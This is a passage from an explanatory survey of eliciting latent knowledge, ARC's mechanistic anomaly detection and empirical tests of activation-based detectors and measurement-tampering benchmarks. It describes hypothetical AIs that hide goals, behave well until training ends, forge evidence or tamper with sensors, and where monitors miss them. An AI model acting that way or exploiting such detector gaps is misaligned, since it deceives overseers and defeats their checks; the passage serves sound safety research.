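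Another approach is to train a model, called an *activation oracle*, to answer questions in ordinary language about activations taken from a text it isn't shown. This is the closest thing in current practice to ARC's reporter. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared an activation oracle with a probe on eight models that had hidden goals and denied having them. The oracle's AUROC was higher by 0.15 to 0.19 on three models, lower by 0.06 on one, and about the same on four, though the researchers caution that the comparison was not like for like. Training an oracle also poses the same difficulty as training ARC's reporter, since somebody has to supply the answers it trains on.

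*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 84.7 per cent at eliciting latent knowledge. This figure isn't comparable with the others because the method takes the correct answer as an input. It finds features that are more active for the correct answer than for the wrong ones, keeps those that make the correct answer more likely, and strengthens them. If the model then gives that answer, it counts as a success. If someone fooled by the perfect photograph used the method on the vault, they would enter "yes" as the correct answer, and the method would search for features that make the model answer "yes".

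The paper's definition of latent knowledge is also too easy to satisfy. It requires only that some weighted sum of activations rank the correct answer above the alternatives, but with four possible answers and 4,096 activations, some weighted sum will nearly always rank any chosen answer first, including a wrong one. The headline also does not match the paper's main table, where the six scores average 83.4 per cent and those for CCS average 74.0, not the 78.5 given in the text.

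### A direction that turns round

The 2026 result that looks most like ARC's counterexample comes from Google DeepMind. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to simple questions, and it worked on new questions. But after they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a couple of reversed answers, the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones.

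The probe might have learned only which answer was expected, so the researchers retrained it with opposite-day examples included, which forced it to find a direction that tracked the truth even under that instruction. They then replayed scripted conversations to the model. In one, the model's side of the script drifts into claims about the spiritual power of chakras, and by the end the model is calling itself a god. After that conversation, the probe still worked on basic science questions, but its readings on questions about chakras reversed. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8 per cent to zero.

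In another script, two copies of a model argued over whether they were conscious, and the readings flipped with the side the model was playing. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had hardly any effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the direction follows the role the model is playing at that moment, and doubt that the model's underlying knowledge has changed.

If so, the probe had passed every test on its training questions, including some designed to detect the feature most likely to be mistaken for truth, and then tracked what a character would believe. ARC had found the same pattern in theory when it tried to rule out the human simulator with better training data. But the researchers tried only a few conversations, and they read the activations after the answer was already in the text. The truth may also have remained readable in another direction that nobody looked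 for.

### Does this make the worst case less likely?

Someone who thinks so can point out that the probes on the quirky models were only weighted sums, the simplest kind of reporter. Their training labels were consistent with both "what the model will output" and "what is true", yet the probes in the middle layers mostly learned the truth. Some of ARC's counterexamples need a predictor that stores its beliefs in a list where no belief has a fixed position, and a fixed weighted sum would fail on such a network. A breaker can still argue that stronger models will be different, but now has to explain why they would lack an arrangement that so many weaker models share.

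The reply is that these results don't cover the cases ARC was worried about. Successes on other networks don't make failure implausible in those cases. The experiments tested human concepts in models that had learned from text people wrote. Most importantly, every experiment needed an answer key, so a probe whose output matched the truth wherever somebody could check, and human opinion everywhere else, would have earned the same scores.

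The first argument should matter a good deal to a developer deciding whether to attach a probe to the next model. It matters much less for ARC's question, and the evidence on larger models is mixed. The share recovered from the quirky models rose with the ability of the base model, up to 12 billion parameters. In the Gemma 3 family, the readings hardly changed during a conversation at 4 billion parameters, changed more at 12 billion, and reversed most strongly at 27 billion.

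## Mechanistic anomaly detection: flagging outputs produced for unusual reasons

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues suggested a way to tell a direct translator from a human simulator without checking more answers. Their consistency penalties measured whether a reporter's answers fit together, and they proposed also examining why the answers fit together. They were more excited about this idea than about any of their penalties, though they admitted that it was vague.

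People expect a diamond that is in the room at minute 10 to still be there at minute 11, and both reporters give answers that match this expectation. The direct translator does so because something in the predictor keeps diamonds in place from one minute to the next, whereas the human simulator looks for a consistent story that fits the footage.

Christiano and colleagues thought of a reason roughly as a way to verify that the answers will be consistent. The most laborious way is to run the whole predictor on many inputs and check the answers. But suppose one neuron is active when the diamond is in the room at minute 10, another is active when it is there at minute 11, and a large weight connects the first to the second. That weight explains most of the consistency. The rest of the explanation is a few facts about how active the neurons usually are, since a strong signal from elsewhere could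 cancel the weight's effect.

A developer could then train a reporter and a reason for its consistency as a pair, and penalize bad reasons. Shorter reasons might be better, or reasons that depend on facts about the predictor instead of facts about the reporter. The most principled version compares two probabilities:

P(this reason | the reporter translates correctly) / P(this reason | the reporter is a random one)

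If only one reporter in a million translates correctly, this ratio would have to exceed about a million before anyone should trust the reporter. Christiano and colleagues hoped that a human simulator would score badly, because its search for a consistent story already explains its consistency. They could not yet define any of these quantities.

### The normal reason in the vault

By November 2022, this had become the core of ARC's work on ELK. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, in which Christiano describes joint work with Mark Xu, applies the question directly to the predictor and needs no reporter. The developer first collects scenes in which the diamond both appears to stay in the vault and does stay there, then finds an explanation, π, of why the predictor's weights produce that appearance on those inputs. When a new plan produces the same appearance, the developer tests whether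 π still explains it.

The appearance of a diamond that stays put is a very specific pattern across millions of pixels, in which several cameras' views agree and the object looks the same from one frame to the next. ARC wanted an explanation, based only on the predictor's weights and inputs, of why it forecasts this pattern. The fact that training rewarded accurate forecasts explains the prediction equally well when somebody has tampered with the cameras.

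If the predictor simulates physics, π might be that the camera picks up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms, so the light looks the same in every frame. In an ordinary scene, the predictor's computation matches π and raises no alarm. If a thief tapes a perfect photograph of the diamond over the lens, the footage is the same, but the light no longer comes from those atoms, so π does not explain the footage and the developer rejects the plan.

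A quicker robber might swap the diamond for a fake between two frames. The image stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and made something that reflects light in the same way, so π fails again. It fails even if the replica matches the diamond atom for atom. Atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because small disturbances are too weak to move them, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to leave everything as it was. The 2021 report used a similar test to decide what counts as a plain failure. If someone replaces a chair with an identical one at 7:05, "nothing has happened to the chair" is the wrong explanation for why it looks the same.

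ARC calls the general task mechanistic anomaly detection. Let f be some property of a model's output, such as how safe the diamond appears, and let D be the trusted data. For a new input x*, the task is to find out how much of the difference

f(x*) − average of f over D

comes from the mechanisms that make f vary on D, and how much comes from new ones.

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual measurements. In an interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Xu compared it to a factory that discards any widget whose measurements are far from the average. A mechanistic detector instead looks at how the model handles an input. It may flag an ordinary-looking scene if the model handles it in an unusual way, and may not flag an odd-looking scene if the model handles it as usual.

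### An alarm in place of an answer

Mechanistic anomaly detection differs from interpretability as most researchers practise it, because nobody has to understand the explanation. The explanation, π, may refer to thousands of quantities that have no names in any human language. It only has to account for the predictor's behaviour on trusted data and be precise enough for a program to check on new inputs. The ontology mismatch that so many contest entries failed to overcome matters much less here, because the method does not require translating "diamond" into the predictor's terms.

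Mechanistic anomaly detection also partly avoids the problem of choosing an interpretation. Because π assigns no words to anything, it can't label eggs "diamond", as a dictionary could while passing every test on the training scenes. But several explanations may account for the trusted data equally well and differ on whether they cover a new scene. ARC's solution is to raise an alarm if *any* adequate explanation fails to cover that scene, much as Christiano and colleagues would have acted on a warning from one reporter among twenty. People still have to vouch that nobody tampered with the sensors in the trusted scenes.

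In return, the developer gives up most of what a reporter would provide. The developer cannot learn from an alarm whether the diamond is gone, who took it or how, and cannot ask follow-up questions. This may be enough for choosing among plans, since the vault's owner can reject any plan that raises an alarm. It is less helpful when the model is already acting in the world. Xu usually imagines developers taking the model offline and retraining it on the case that raised the alarm. But ARC concedes that a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe in some settings, and that people may be unable to judge the flagged case well enough to retrain on it.

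The same alarm might catch a model that behaves well only during training. ARC's example is a video predictor with a hidden goal of maximizing the number of paperclips. In training it predicts accurately in order to survive, so its outputs depend on its beliefs about the world. Later it makes false predictions to help a robot rebellion, and its outputs then depend on its strategy. The same parts of the network produce both sets of predictions, but a good explanation of the training behaviour should not cover the false ones.

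### Heuristic arguments

Mechanistic anomaly detection depends on what counts as an explanation, and ARC did not have an adequate definition. One candidate is a proof, but ARC did not expect anyone to prove, from the weights of a complex predictor, that diamonds usually stay where they are. Another is a circuit that people can read, like those Olah and colleagues traced in image classifiers, but that would again require the predictor's concepts to make sense to people.

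ARC wanted a form of explanation weaker than a proof and less tied to human concepts than a readable circuit, so it turned to heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity without proving it, and anyone can revise the argument after noticing a new fact. It starts from the presumption of independence, treating quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. ARC described formalizing this presumption as central to its approach to ELK.

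Mathematicians already reason this way about prime numbers. Near one million, about 7.24 per cent of numbers are prime. To estimate how often n and n + 2 are both prime, presume that the two are independent:

0.0724 × 0.0724 = 0.52%

Now somebody points out that n and n + 2 are either both even or both odd. The even pairs contain no primes at this size, and 14.48 per cent of the odd numbers are prime, which changes the estimate to

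0.5 × 0.1448 × 0.1448 = 1.05%

The next correction is for multiples of 3. If n and n + 2 were independent, neither would be a multiple of 3 in 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of cases. The actual fraction is only 1/3, because they are never both multiples of 3. The estimate is therefore multiplied by 3/4, which gives 0.79 per cent. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and all the larger primes bring it to about 0.69 per cent. Over all the numbers up to a million, this method predicts about 8,250 such pairs, and the true count is 8,169.

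None of these steps proves anything about a particular pair, and new facts raised the estimate and then lowered it, which can't happen to the conclusion of a valid proof. The same approach could work on a network, by estimating the averages and variances of the activations layer by layer and including a connection between two activations only where the weights create one. In the discussion of the proposal, Christiano stressed that such an argument has to explain which activations are correlated and why that leads to the predictions, and that a bare assertion that the predictor works is not enough.

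Heuristic arguments also suit anomaly detection because they have separate parts, so someone can leave out one connection and see how much of the estimate depends on it. ARC thought causal scrubbing, Redwood Research's method for testing explanations of neural networks, might serve the same purpose.

### Leaving out parts of the explanation

The explanation has to be divided into pieces because a real predictor will have many reasons for forecasting that the diamond looks safe. It may even assign some probability to tampering in the trusted scenes, although none occurred. The best explanation of its forecasts would then include tampering as one way a diamond can appear safe. That full explanation would also apply to a new scene with tampering, so the scene would not trigger an alarm.

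ARC therefore considers every partial explanation that still covers nearly all of the training behaviour. In the simplest case, the reasons never overlap and have probabilities p₁, …, p_N. The developer chooses a small number ε, larger than the total share of bad reasons in training, and calls a set S of reasons "plausibly good" if

sum of the pₖ in S ≥ (1 − ε) × (p₁ + … + p_N)

For each new scene, the developer looks for the plausibly good set that explains the least of it, and raises an alarm if that set leaves the scene unexplained. The shares below are invented, and ε is set at 0.5 per cent.

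| Why the diamond appears safe | Share in training | Can a plausibly good set omit it? | Alarm in a new scene of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 69.7% | No | No |
| The lock stops the robber | 29.9% | No | No |
| A guard dog scares the robber away | 0.3% | Yes | Yes, wrongly |
| A photograph covers the lens | 0.1% | Yes | Yes, rightly |

The developer only had to know that bad reasons made up less than 0.5 per cent of the total, not which row was tampering. Lowering ε to 0.2 per cent would remove the false alarm about the dog. ARC also gives a case in which lowering ε is harder. If a billion equally common mechanisms can keep a diamond looking the same and ε is one in a billion, any one of them could be left out. A developer could then lower ε further, or ask the AI for plans that rely on the different mechanisms about as often as the training scenes did.

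The method also needs a limit on what a partial explanation may omit. If it could omit individual scenes, as a classifier trained to pick them out might, it could omit any new scene and everything would raise an alarm. The options have to be more like terms in a sum, and whether heuristic arguments for a real network divide so neatly is an open question. (Researchers who test anomaly detection today mostly use simpler statistics of activations, and in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* such detectors work well on some tasks.)

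### Harmless novelty

The guard dog appeared in the training data, but a vault AI might invent a defence that nobody has seen before. The diamond would then be safe for a new reason, and the alarm may flag the defence as it would flag tampering. ARC considered this more serious than the false alarms that a better ε would fix.

Xu divides the problem in two. In the easier half, new inputs come from the same source as the trusted ones. Xu argues that a developer with a million trusted examples can flag every mechanism absent from them and expect a false alarm only about once in a million cases. That is true if the model relies on a moderate number of mechanisms. If it relied on a billion equally likely ones, the examples would miss almost all of them, and about 99.9 per cent of new inputs would trigger a false alarm.

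Xu replies to this sort of worry that models reuse general methods. A model that has learned to add can use the same algorithm to add larger numbers than it has ever seen, and doing so should not count as an anomaly. Similarly, an AI journalist might report a coup the way it reports other news. Filan doubted that this would be enough. An AI that commands an army would have to think about a revolt in its own ranks for the first time. Its reasoning might still be "the same" if described very abstractly, but so would the reasoning of an AI that had always been waiting for a chance to take over and finally did. Xu called this an extremely valid objection.

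The forum user Vaniver worried most about the harder half, in which the world itself has changed. Vaniver pointed out that the important uses of AI typically require unusual reasons. For example, if a new drug cures a cancer, there are no past examples of it doing so "for the normal reason". Christiano replied that the reason the patient *appears on camera* to be healthy should be normal, even if the drug keeps the patient healthy in a completely new way.

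A single camera isn't enough to make that distinction, because everything that leads to the image is part of the reason for it. ARC suggests using two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If nobody tries to steal the diamond, or if a clever new defence stops the robber, both sensors' readings look right because the diamond is safe. If the robber tampers with both sensors, the readings still look right, but the diamond's safety is no longer the reason.

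To exploit this, the developer again looks for partial explanations that cover the training data, but now they must explain why the sensors agree. They must also account for each sensor separately in the new scene. With the clever defence, a partial explanation has to include the step from the defence to the diamond's safety, since otherwise it can't account for either sensor's reading. It already includes the step from safety to the sensors' agreement, which it needs for the training data. Together these steps explain why the sensors agree in the new scene, so there is no alarm. With tampering, a partial explanation can include a step from the robber to each sensor but leave out the robber as a reason for their agreement. The agreement is then unexplained, and the alarm goes off.

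This is the most promising answer to Vaniver, but it is only a sketch. ARC put the idea aside until it knew more about how explanations work. Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, later wrote that he expected false alarms even if a robber just brought a slightly different drill, while colleagues expected them only in stranger situations. Nobody could settle this disagreement without a working algorithm.

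### Can one explanation cover both good and bad cases?

Missing a theft would be worse than raising a false alarm, because it would defeat the detector's purpose. Ramana Kumar, one of the contest winners, worried that π might still apply when the diamond was gone. Suppose a group of circuits in the predictor behaves like a belief that objects persist on every training scene, but doesn't actually represent that belief. On a new input, the same circuits might produce the same footage even though somebody has stolen the diamond.

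Christiano was willing to assume the predictor's concepts were as strange as possible, but did not think this could happen. Something, such as a fake or a doctored camera, must make the stolen diamond look undisturbed, and the predictor's computation must reflect it. It is then enough for *some* partial explanation to cover the training scenes but not the theft. He asked for a concrete counterexample, even one set in invented physics, and said he could not find one.

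Vikrant Varma, who had shared a contest prize with Kumar, raised the case of a model that has bad aims but whose mechanisms stay the same. In every scene, its ordinary reasoning includes a step that determines whether to tell the truth or betray its owners, so an explanation of its behaviour in training will include that step. Christiano answered that in training the step always results in "tell the truth". A partial explanation can therefore replace the step with that fixed result and still account for the training data equally well. When the model one day reaches a different result, the partial explanation fails, triggering an alarm.

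Xu gave the same answer when Filan described an AI that plans to behave until day 50. If training ends on day 40, the check "is it before day 50?" is always true during training, and any explanation of the good behaviour has to include this. On day 50 the check becomes false. But a harmless check on whether the year is before 2024 changes in the same way, so using this rule to catch the AI means accepting more false alarms. Christiano's answer would be weaker for a model that had already carried out small, unnoticed betrayals during training, because the model's conclusion would no longer be constant.

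Kumar also objected that the approach was unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a predictor that knows the diamond is gone while the usual explanation still holds, but a defender could always say that such a predictor did not really know. Christiano disagreed, arguing that one could look for a network that plainly distinguishes two mechanisms when no heuristic argument does, or for a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with sensors without any difference in explanation. If ARC ever had a working method, experiments could also test it on planted and natural examples. This answers the objection in principle, but until someone defines exactly what a heuristic argument is, the search for counterexamples has to rely on intuition.

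There is a further question of cost, because two mechanisms could be different and still be very hard to tell apart. Christiano's example is the equation

xⁿ = x (mod n)

which means that xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n. It holds for every x if n is prime. It also holds for every x if n is one of the rare Carmichael numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, which are not prime. The equation alone can't separate these cases, but a small change to the test can, and it is quick to compute. In every example Christiano knew with two clearly different mechanisms, some efficient method could distinguish them. He did not know whether this was a general rule or luck, and ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* took up the question. If the rule fails, a predictor might treat real and apparent safety differently in a way that no affordable check could reveal.

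### The cost of finding explanations

ARC had split its work into defining explanations, using them to detect anomalies, and finding them for real networks. In 2022, ARC already thought there was a good chance that finding these explanations would be impossible. It found this less discouraging because, in the known hard cases, gradient descent seemed unable to learn the direct translator even with correct labels, so every approach to ELK might fail there.

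Charlie Steiner raised a different worry, that inspecting the first AI might take a second, inspecting the second might take a third, and so on. Christiano replied that finding an explanation is a search problem whose results a program can check, so the searcher doesn't have to be trustworthy. This seems right if ARC can write down the check, which again requires a definition of explanation.

The fullest criticism is *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), which looks back on Matolcsi's time as a researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. By then, ARC planned to run an automatic search for explanations alongside a model's training, with a budget set as a percentage of the training compute. The search would try to explain the most important behaviour first.

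Matolcsi worried most about what ARC called empirical regularities. GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because it learned a fact about the world, and nothing inside the network explains why the two names go together. An explanation has to take such facts as given. But if it may also take as given that the model behaves well whenever people ask it to, it explains nothing that matters. Other facts fall between these two cases. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A search that is rewarded for connecting them could run out of resources rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never reach the reasoning that might hide deception. Matolcsi knew of no good plan for directing the search.

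Another objection makes Kumar's worry more concrete. People explain the food on a shop's shelves by saying that the staff are competent and filling the shelves is their job. Explanations need steps like this in a world full of agents. But "the AI is competent and its goal is to make the cameras show a diamond" explains the footage equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras. Matolcsi never learned which explanations of this kind ARC would accept.

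Matolcsi put the chance of the ambitious plan working at about 0 per cent, while colleagues usually said 10 to 20. He acknowledges that this may sound overconfident, and adds that with stakes this high, any larger number would have been a reason to stay at ARC. His figure is therefore best taken as a strong opinion, and the specific gaps are better evidence. An ARC researcher replying in the comments agreed that false alarms and empirical regularities were among the most serious problems. The researcher thought a theory of heuristic arguments that worked on neural networks would be useful for something even if the larger plan failed, but later conceded that no realistic use in alignment could avoid empirical regularities.

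### ARC's direction in 2025 and 2026

ARC spent much of its effort on networks that perform small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. These tasks involve no facts about the outside world, so in principle everything has an explanation. One researcher at ARC described the organisation's theoretical progress in 2025 as the fastest since 2022. This progress came partly from methods that estimate a computation's average output by analysing it, and can compete with running the computation on many random inputs.

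This work changed ARC's answer to Matolcsi. In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC replied under Matolcsi's essay that ARC no longer accepted any fact about a pure computation without an explanation. If a chess program is 96.2 per cent less likely to win after losing its queen, ARC should be able to derive that figure from the program more accurately than by playing out games. Only facts about outside data may remain unexplained, and simpler ones are preferable. "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of a model, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the search should not select it.

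The reply also stops trying to direct the search towards important questions. ARC now hopes for a single explanation, about as large as the network, that would let an estimator answer typical questions about the network, with extra computing time for unimportant details. This removes one of Matolcsi's objections by making the goal much more ambitious. It also makes failure easier to recognise, since ARC can no longer excuse a wrong estimate by calling the fact a regularity.

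Anomaly detection has become less prominent in ARC's plan. ARC now hopes to monitor training as it adds structure to a model, turn that structure into advice for an estimator, and use the estimator to predict quantities that matter for safety. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, now the organisation's executive director, proposes using these predictions to define a better training objective. He still believes that explanations could help define objectives in terms of what causes the sensor readings, as in the vault example. But ARC has spent little time on this recently, because it expects the bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

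The current plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, as mathematicians tend to believe about surprising patterns in numbers. Christiano thinks this is very likely. The second is that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training the network to do it, which he thinks is less likely than not.

### How the forecasts have fared

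In 2021, Christiano gave a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change ARC's picture of ELK. ARC's picture did change. At the end of that year, Christiano wrote that ARC had a clearer idea of how heuristic arguments capture different reasons, a way to credit an effect to one part of an argument, and a strategy of searching over partial explanations. He added that ARC had given up on the "easy outs", meaning penalties and other simple options. But it is hard to call this major progress on the problem itself, since ARC still could not say what an explanation was.

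His other estimate, a 50 per cent chance that a worst-case solution exists, had no deadline. Neither did Xu's estimate, given after the contest, of a one in three chance for a worst-case solution to the whole problem. Five years on, ARC has not produced such a solution, and nobody has shown that one is impossible. The impossibility theorem by Friedl and colleagues does not rule out a method that uses explanations to favour honest agents.

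Christiano's most recent estimate is that ARC has about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. This is not directly comparable with his earlier figure of 50 per cent, because the new forecast concerns one organisation's plan and has a deadline. It will also be easier to check, since he expects that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

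## How anomaly detectors have performed in tests

ARC's version of mechanistic anomaly detection needs an explanation, π, that a program can check. Nobody yet knows how to produce one for a large network, so experimenters have tested a simpler method. They run a model on trusted inputs, record its activations, and score each new input by how far the activations it produces are from the recorded ones. They hope that when the model answers for a different reason than it did on the trusted inputs, its activations will be unusual, so that a large distance can serve as a proxy for a failure of π.

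### Measuring how unusual a state is

The most common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how activations normally vary together. Let x be the activations for a new input and μ their average over the trusted inputs. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair moves together. Then

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Suppose a detector reads just two of the vault predictor's activations. One rises with how brightly the diamond shines in the predicted footage, and the other with how much light the predictor infers the stone is reflecting. Rescale both so that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on trusted scenes, and let their correlation be 0.9. For values a and b, the formula becomes

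d² = (a² − 2 × 0.9 × ab + b²) / (1 − 0.9²)

In an ordinary, well-lit scene, both activations might be 1, which gives d² = 0.2 / 0.19 and a distance of about 1.0. If a thief tapes a photograph over the lens, the first might still be 1 while the second falls to −1, which gives d² = 3.8 / 0.19 = 20 and a distance of about 4.5. The distance is larger because trusted scenes hardly ever combine a bright image with a dim stone, even though neither value is unusual alone.

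A detector flags an input as anomalous when its score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more anomalies but also flags more normal inputs. The ROC curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs flagged at every threshold. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input. If three anomalies score 9, 7 and 3, and three normal inputs score 8, 2 and 1, the anomaly scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78.

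A detector with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when anomalies are rare. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of plans that involve tampering and wrongly flags 5 per cent of plans that don't. If one plan in a thousand involves tampering, the detector raises more than 50 false alarms for every case it catches.

### New names and harder questions

In 2025, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* compared many detectors on models that answer correctly for Alice and follow a faulty rule for Bob. The research group EleutherAI, which built the original quirky models, had already reached an average AUROC of 0.95 on them. But in those earlier tests, every normal prompt named Alice and every anomalous prompt named Bob, so a detector could succeed from the name alone.

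The new version had 16 names for characters who answer like Alice and 16 for characters who answer like Bob. The trusted set contained the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter, with twelve new names of each kind. A good detector therefore had to accept unfamiliar names and harder questions, and flag only the change from answering like Alice to answering like Bob.

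The researchers tried several scores besides Mahalanobis distance. The local outlier factor compares how densely points are packed around a given point with how densely they are packed around its neighbours. Quantum entropy also identifies directions in which the test data vary much more than the trusted data. It needs a batch of test inputs, so it suits filtering training data better than stopping the first theft.

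On Mistral 7B, Mahalanobis distance on activations had an average AUROC of 0.816, and quantum entropy reached 0.936. On Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.741 and 0.791. Scores varied much more between tasks. The table covers detectors that score one input at a time, and "best" means the detector that scored highest on that task, which a developer would not know in advance.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
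|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Llama never properly learned to treat the two kinds of character differently on the tasks in the last three rows, so those rows are not a fair test on that model. The researchers meant to exclude such cases, but the Llama average of 0.741 matches their detailed results only if it includes all three. Without them, the average rises to 0.857. That figure is also misleading, because it combines about 0.99 on five arithmetic tasks with 0.52, or roughly chance, on populations and sentiment.

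The science questions have another flaw. More than 99 per cent of the easy ones had the answer "true" and more than 99 per cent of the hard ones "false", so even a normal test question looked unlike the trusted data. The population questions had a similar flaw, though detectors on Mistral worked despite it.

The researchers concluded that no detector worked across all models and tasks. They thought the methods might be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and better tests.

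How well the detectors performed depended largely on the distance between the model's average activations for the two kinds of character, relative to the spread of its activations. No detector did well when the squared distance between the averages was less than a hundredth of the total variance. A developer could not check this beforehand, because computing the distance requires examples of the anomaly.

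### What EleutherAI tried and dropped

EleutherAI had hoped to do better by measuring how parts of the network affect the answer, which comes closer to identifying the reason for an answer than measuring distance does. Its researchers used attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, to estimate how the answer would change if they replaced one component's output with its average. But EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the methods based on these estimates consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

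Estimated effects did work in some places where activations failed. When Mistral's task was to judge whether one sentence implied another, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.57 on activations and 0.91 on estimated effects. But combining the two did not help much overall. Averaged over all of Mistral's tasks, the combination scored 0.85, slightly below the 0.87 that EleutherAI had reported for activations alone.

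Two other methods did worse. One trained a probe to tell common misconceptions from correct statements and averaged 0.64. The other suggested "no" as an answer, repeated the question and measured how far the model's reply shifted. It averaged 0.51, about the same as guessing.

EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* describes two attempts to represent Llama's activations better. One used sparse autoencoders, and the other used a normalising flow, a trained function that turns a complicated distribution into a simple one and can be run backwards. Both performed about as well as Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations. The group then made anomaly detection a lower priority and warned that models might develop important anomalous behaviour that its methods could not reliably detect. The results on populations and sentiment support this warning, but the results on tasks that Llama had failed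 to learn do not.

The similar results also weaken the case for running many detectors and acting on an alarm from any of them, as ARC would do with its reporters. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor, and 0.99 with those for a method that counts newly active autoencoder features. Detectors that succeed and fail on the same tasks are unlikely to catch much that the others miss. The AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of only 0.60 with those for an effect-based detector, so adding a detector of that kind might be more useful.

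### A vault written in Python

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) follows ARC's example more closely. It includes programs in which a vault is a list containing a diamond. A protector and a robber each run some code, and then three measurements check the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness and whether its printed contents include the word "Diamond". In one program, the protector changes the code that reports the shine and the contents, and the robber removes the diamond. A hard rock left in the vault passes the hardness check, so all three measurements look right even though the diamond is gone.

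A model first learns to predict the measurements. The detector then has to separate real successes from fake ones, without labels for any of the difficult programs. The diamond task had 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements always matched the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10 per cent were fake successes. Roger and colleagues built three other tasks with the same design.

| Task | What the measurements check | A fake success |
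|---|---|---|
| Stories about an AI with a profit target | The bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | The AI forges the evidence and misses the target |
| Rewritten texts | Happy emotions, predictions and film references | Other instructions add these features |
| Computer code | Whether a function passes its test cases | The function passes every test but is wrong |

Unlike in ordinary anomaly detection, a detector in these benchmarks makes a mistake if it flags a real success, even if that success looks nothing like the trusted programs. Researchers can therefore score how well detectors handle ARC's problem of harmless novelty.

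The most successful approach used failed tampering as training data. If a robber covers the camera but forgets the pressure plate, the measurements contradict each other, so the owner knows something went wrong but not whether the diamond is there. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones with contradictory measurements, then applied it to cases where every measurement looked right. The probe had an AUROC of 0.93 on the diamond task.

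A "dirtiness" probe, which reached 0.91, learned to separate trusted successes from all untrusted successes, both real and fake. It could work only if the fakes were more unusual than the real ones, an assumption that distance-based detectors also depend on. With both probes, the researchers could also choose a threshold without labels by treating the scores as a mixture of two bell curves. They aimed to let through 5 per cent of fakes, and the probes let through 3.8 and 3.5 per cent.

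Roger and colleagues based another technique on ARC's idea of asking why sensors agree. They still trained the model to predict each measurement on every program. They also trained it to predict whether all the measurements would look right, but excluded untrusted programs where they all did from this part of the training. They hoped that this overall prediction would then depend on the diamond instead of on signs of tampering. The technique scored 0.89, but a simpler version that left those programs out of training entirely scored 0.90, so the result is not evidence that the technique worked for the reason they hoped.

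The researchers trained a probe on the true labels as an upper bound for the detectors. They are inconsistent about the diamond task, writing in one place that no technique came close to this bound and in another that four did. On the stories, the probe was nearly perfect and the detectors fell well short of it. Learning from contradictions helped somewhat on the rewritten texts but did not reach the bound. On the code task, nothing did clearly better than the simplest baselines.

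This may be partly because contradictory measurements are not always a sign of tampering. A function that is wrong but doesn't tamper with the tests often passes some and fails others. The diamond scores also come from a simplified test set, which left out programs where the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have looked right even if the diamond were gone. These made up half of the programs generated. An owner would often face such cases, for example when a robber fakes the camera's picture but fails to open the vault.

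### Do trusted examples explain the output?

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, came closer to testing why a network produced an output. They made many small random changes to the network's weights and, after each one, measured the loss on some trusted examples and on the output under test. If two outputs depend on the same parts of the network, the same changes should damage both.

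Suppose four changes raise the loss on a trusted example by 1, 2, 3 and 4 units. If they raise the loss on a new output by 2, 4, 6 and 8, the correlation is 1. If they raise it by 5, 1, 7 and 3, the correlation is 0. The basic score for a new input x is

average over trusted examples z of correlation(loss on z, loss on the model's own output for x)

and a low score raises the alarm. No true label for x is necessary, because the method measures the loss against whatever the model actually said.

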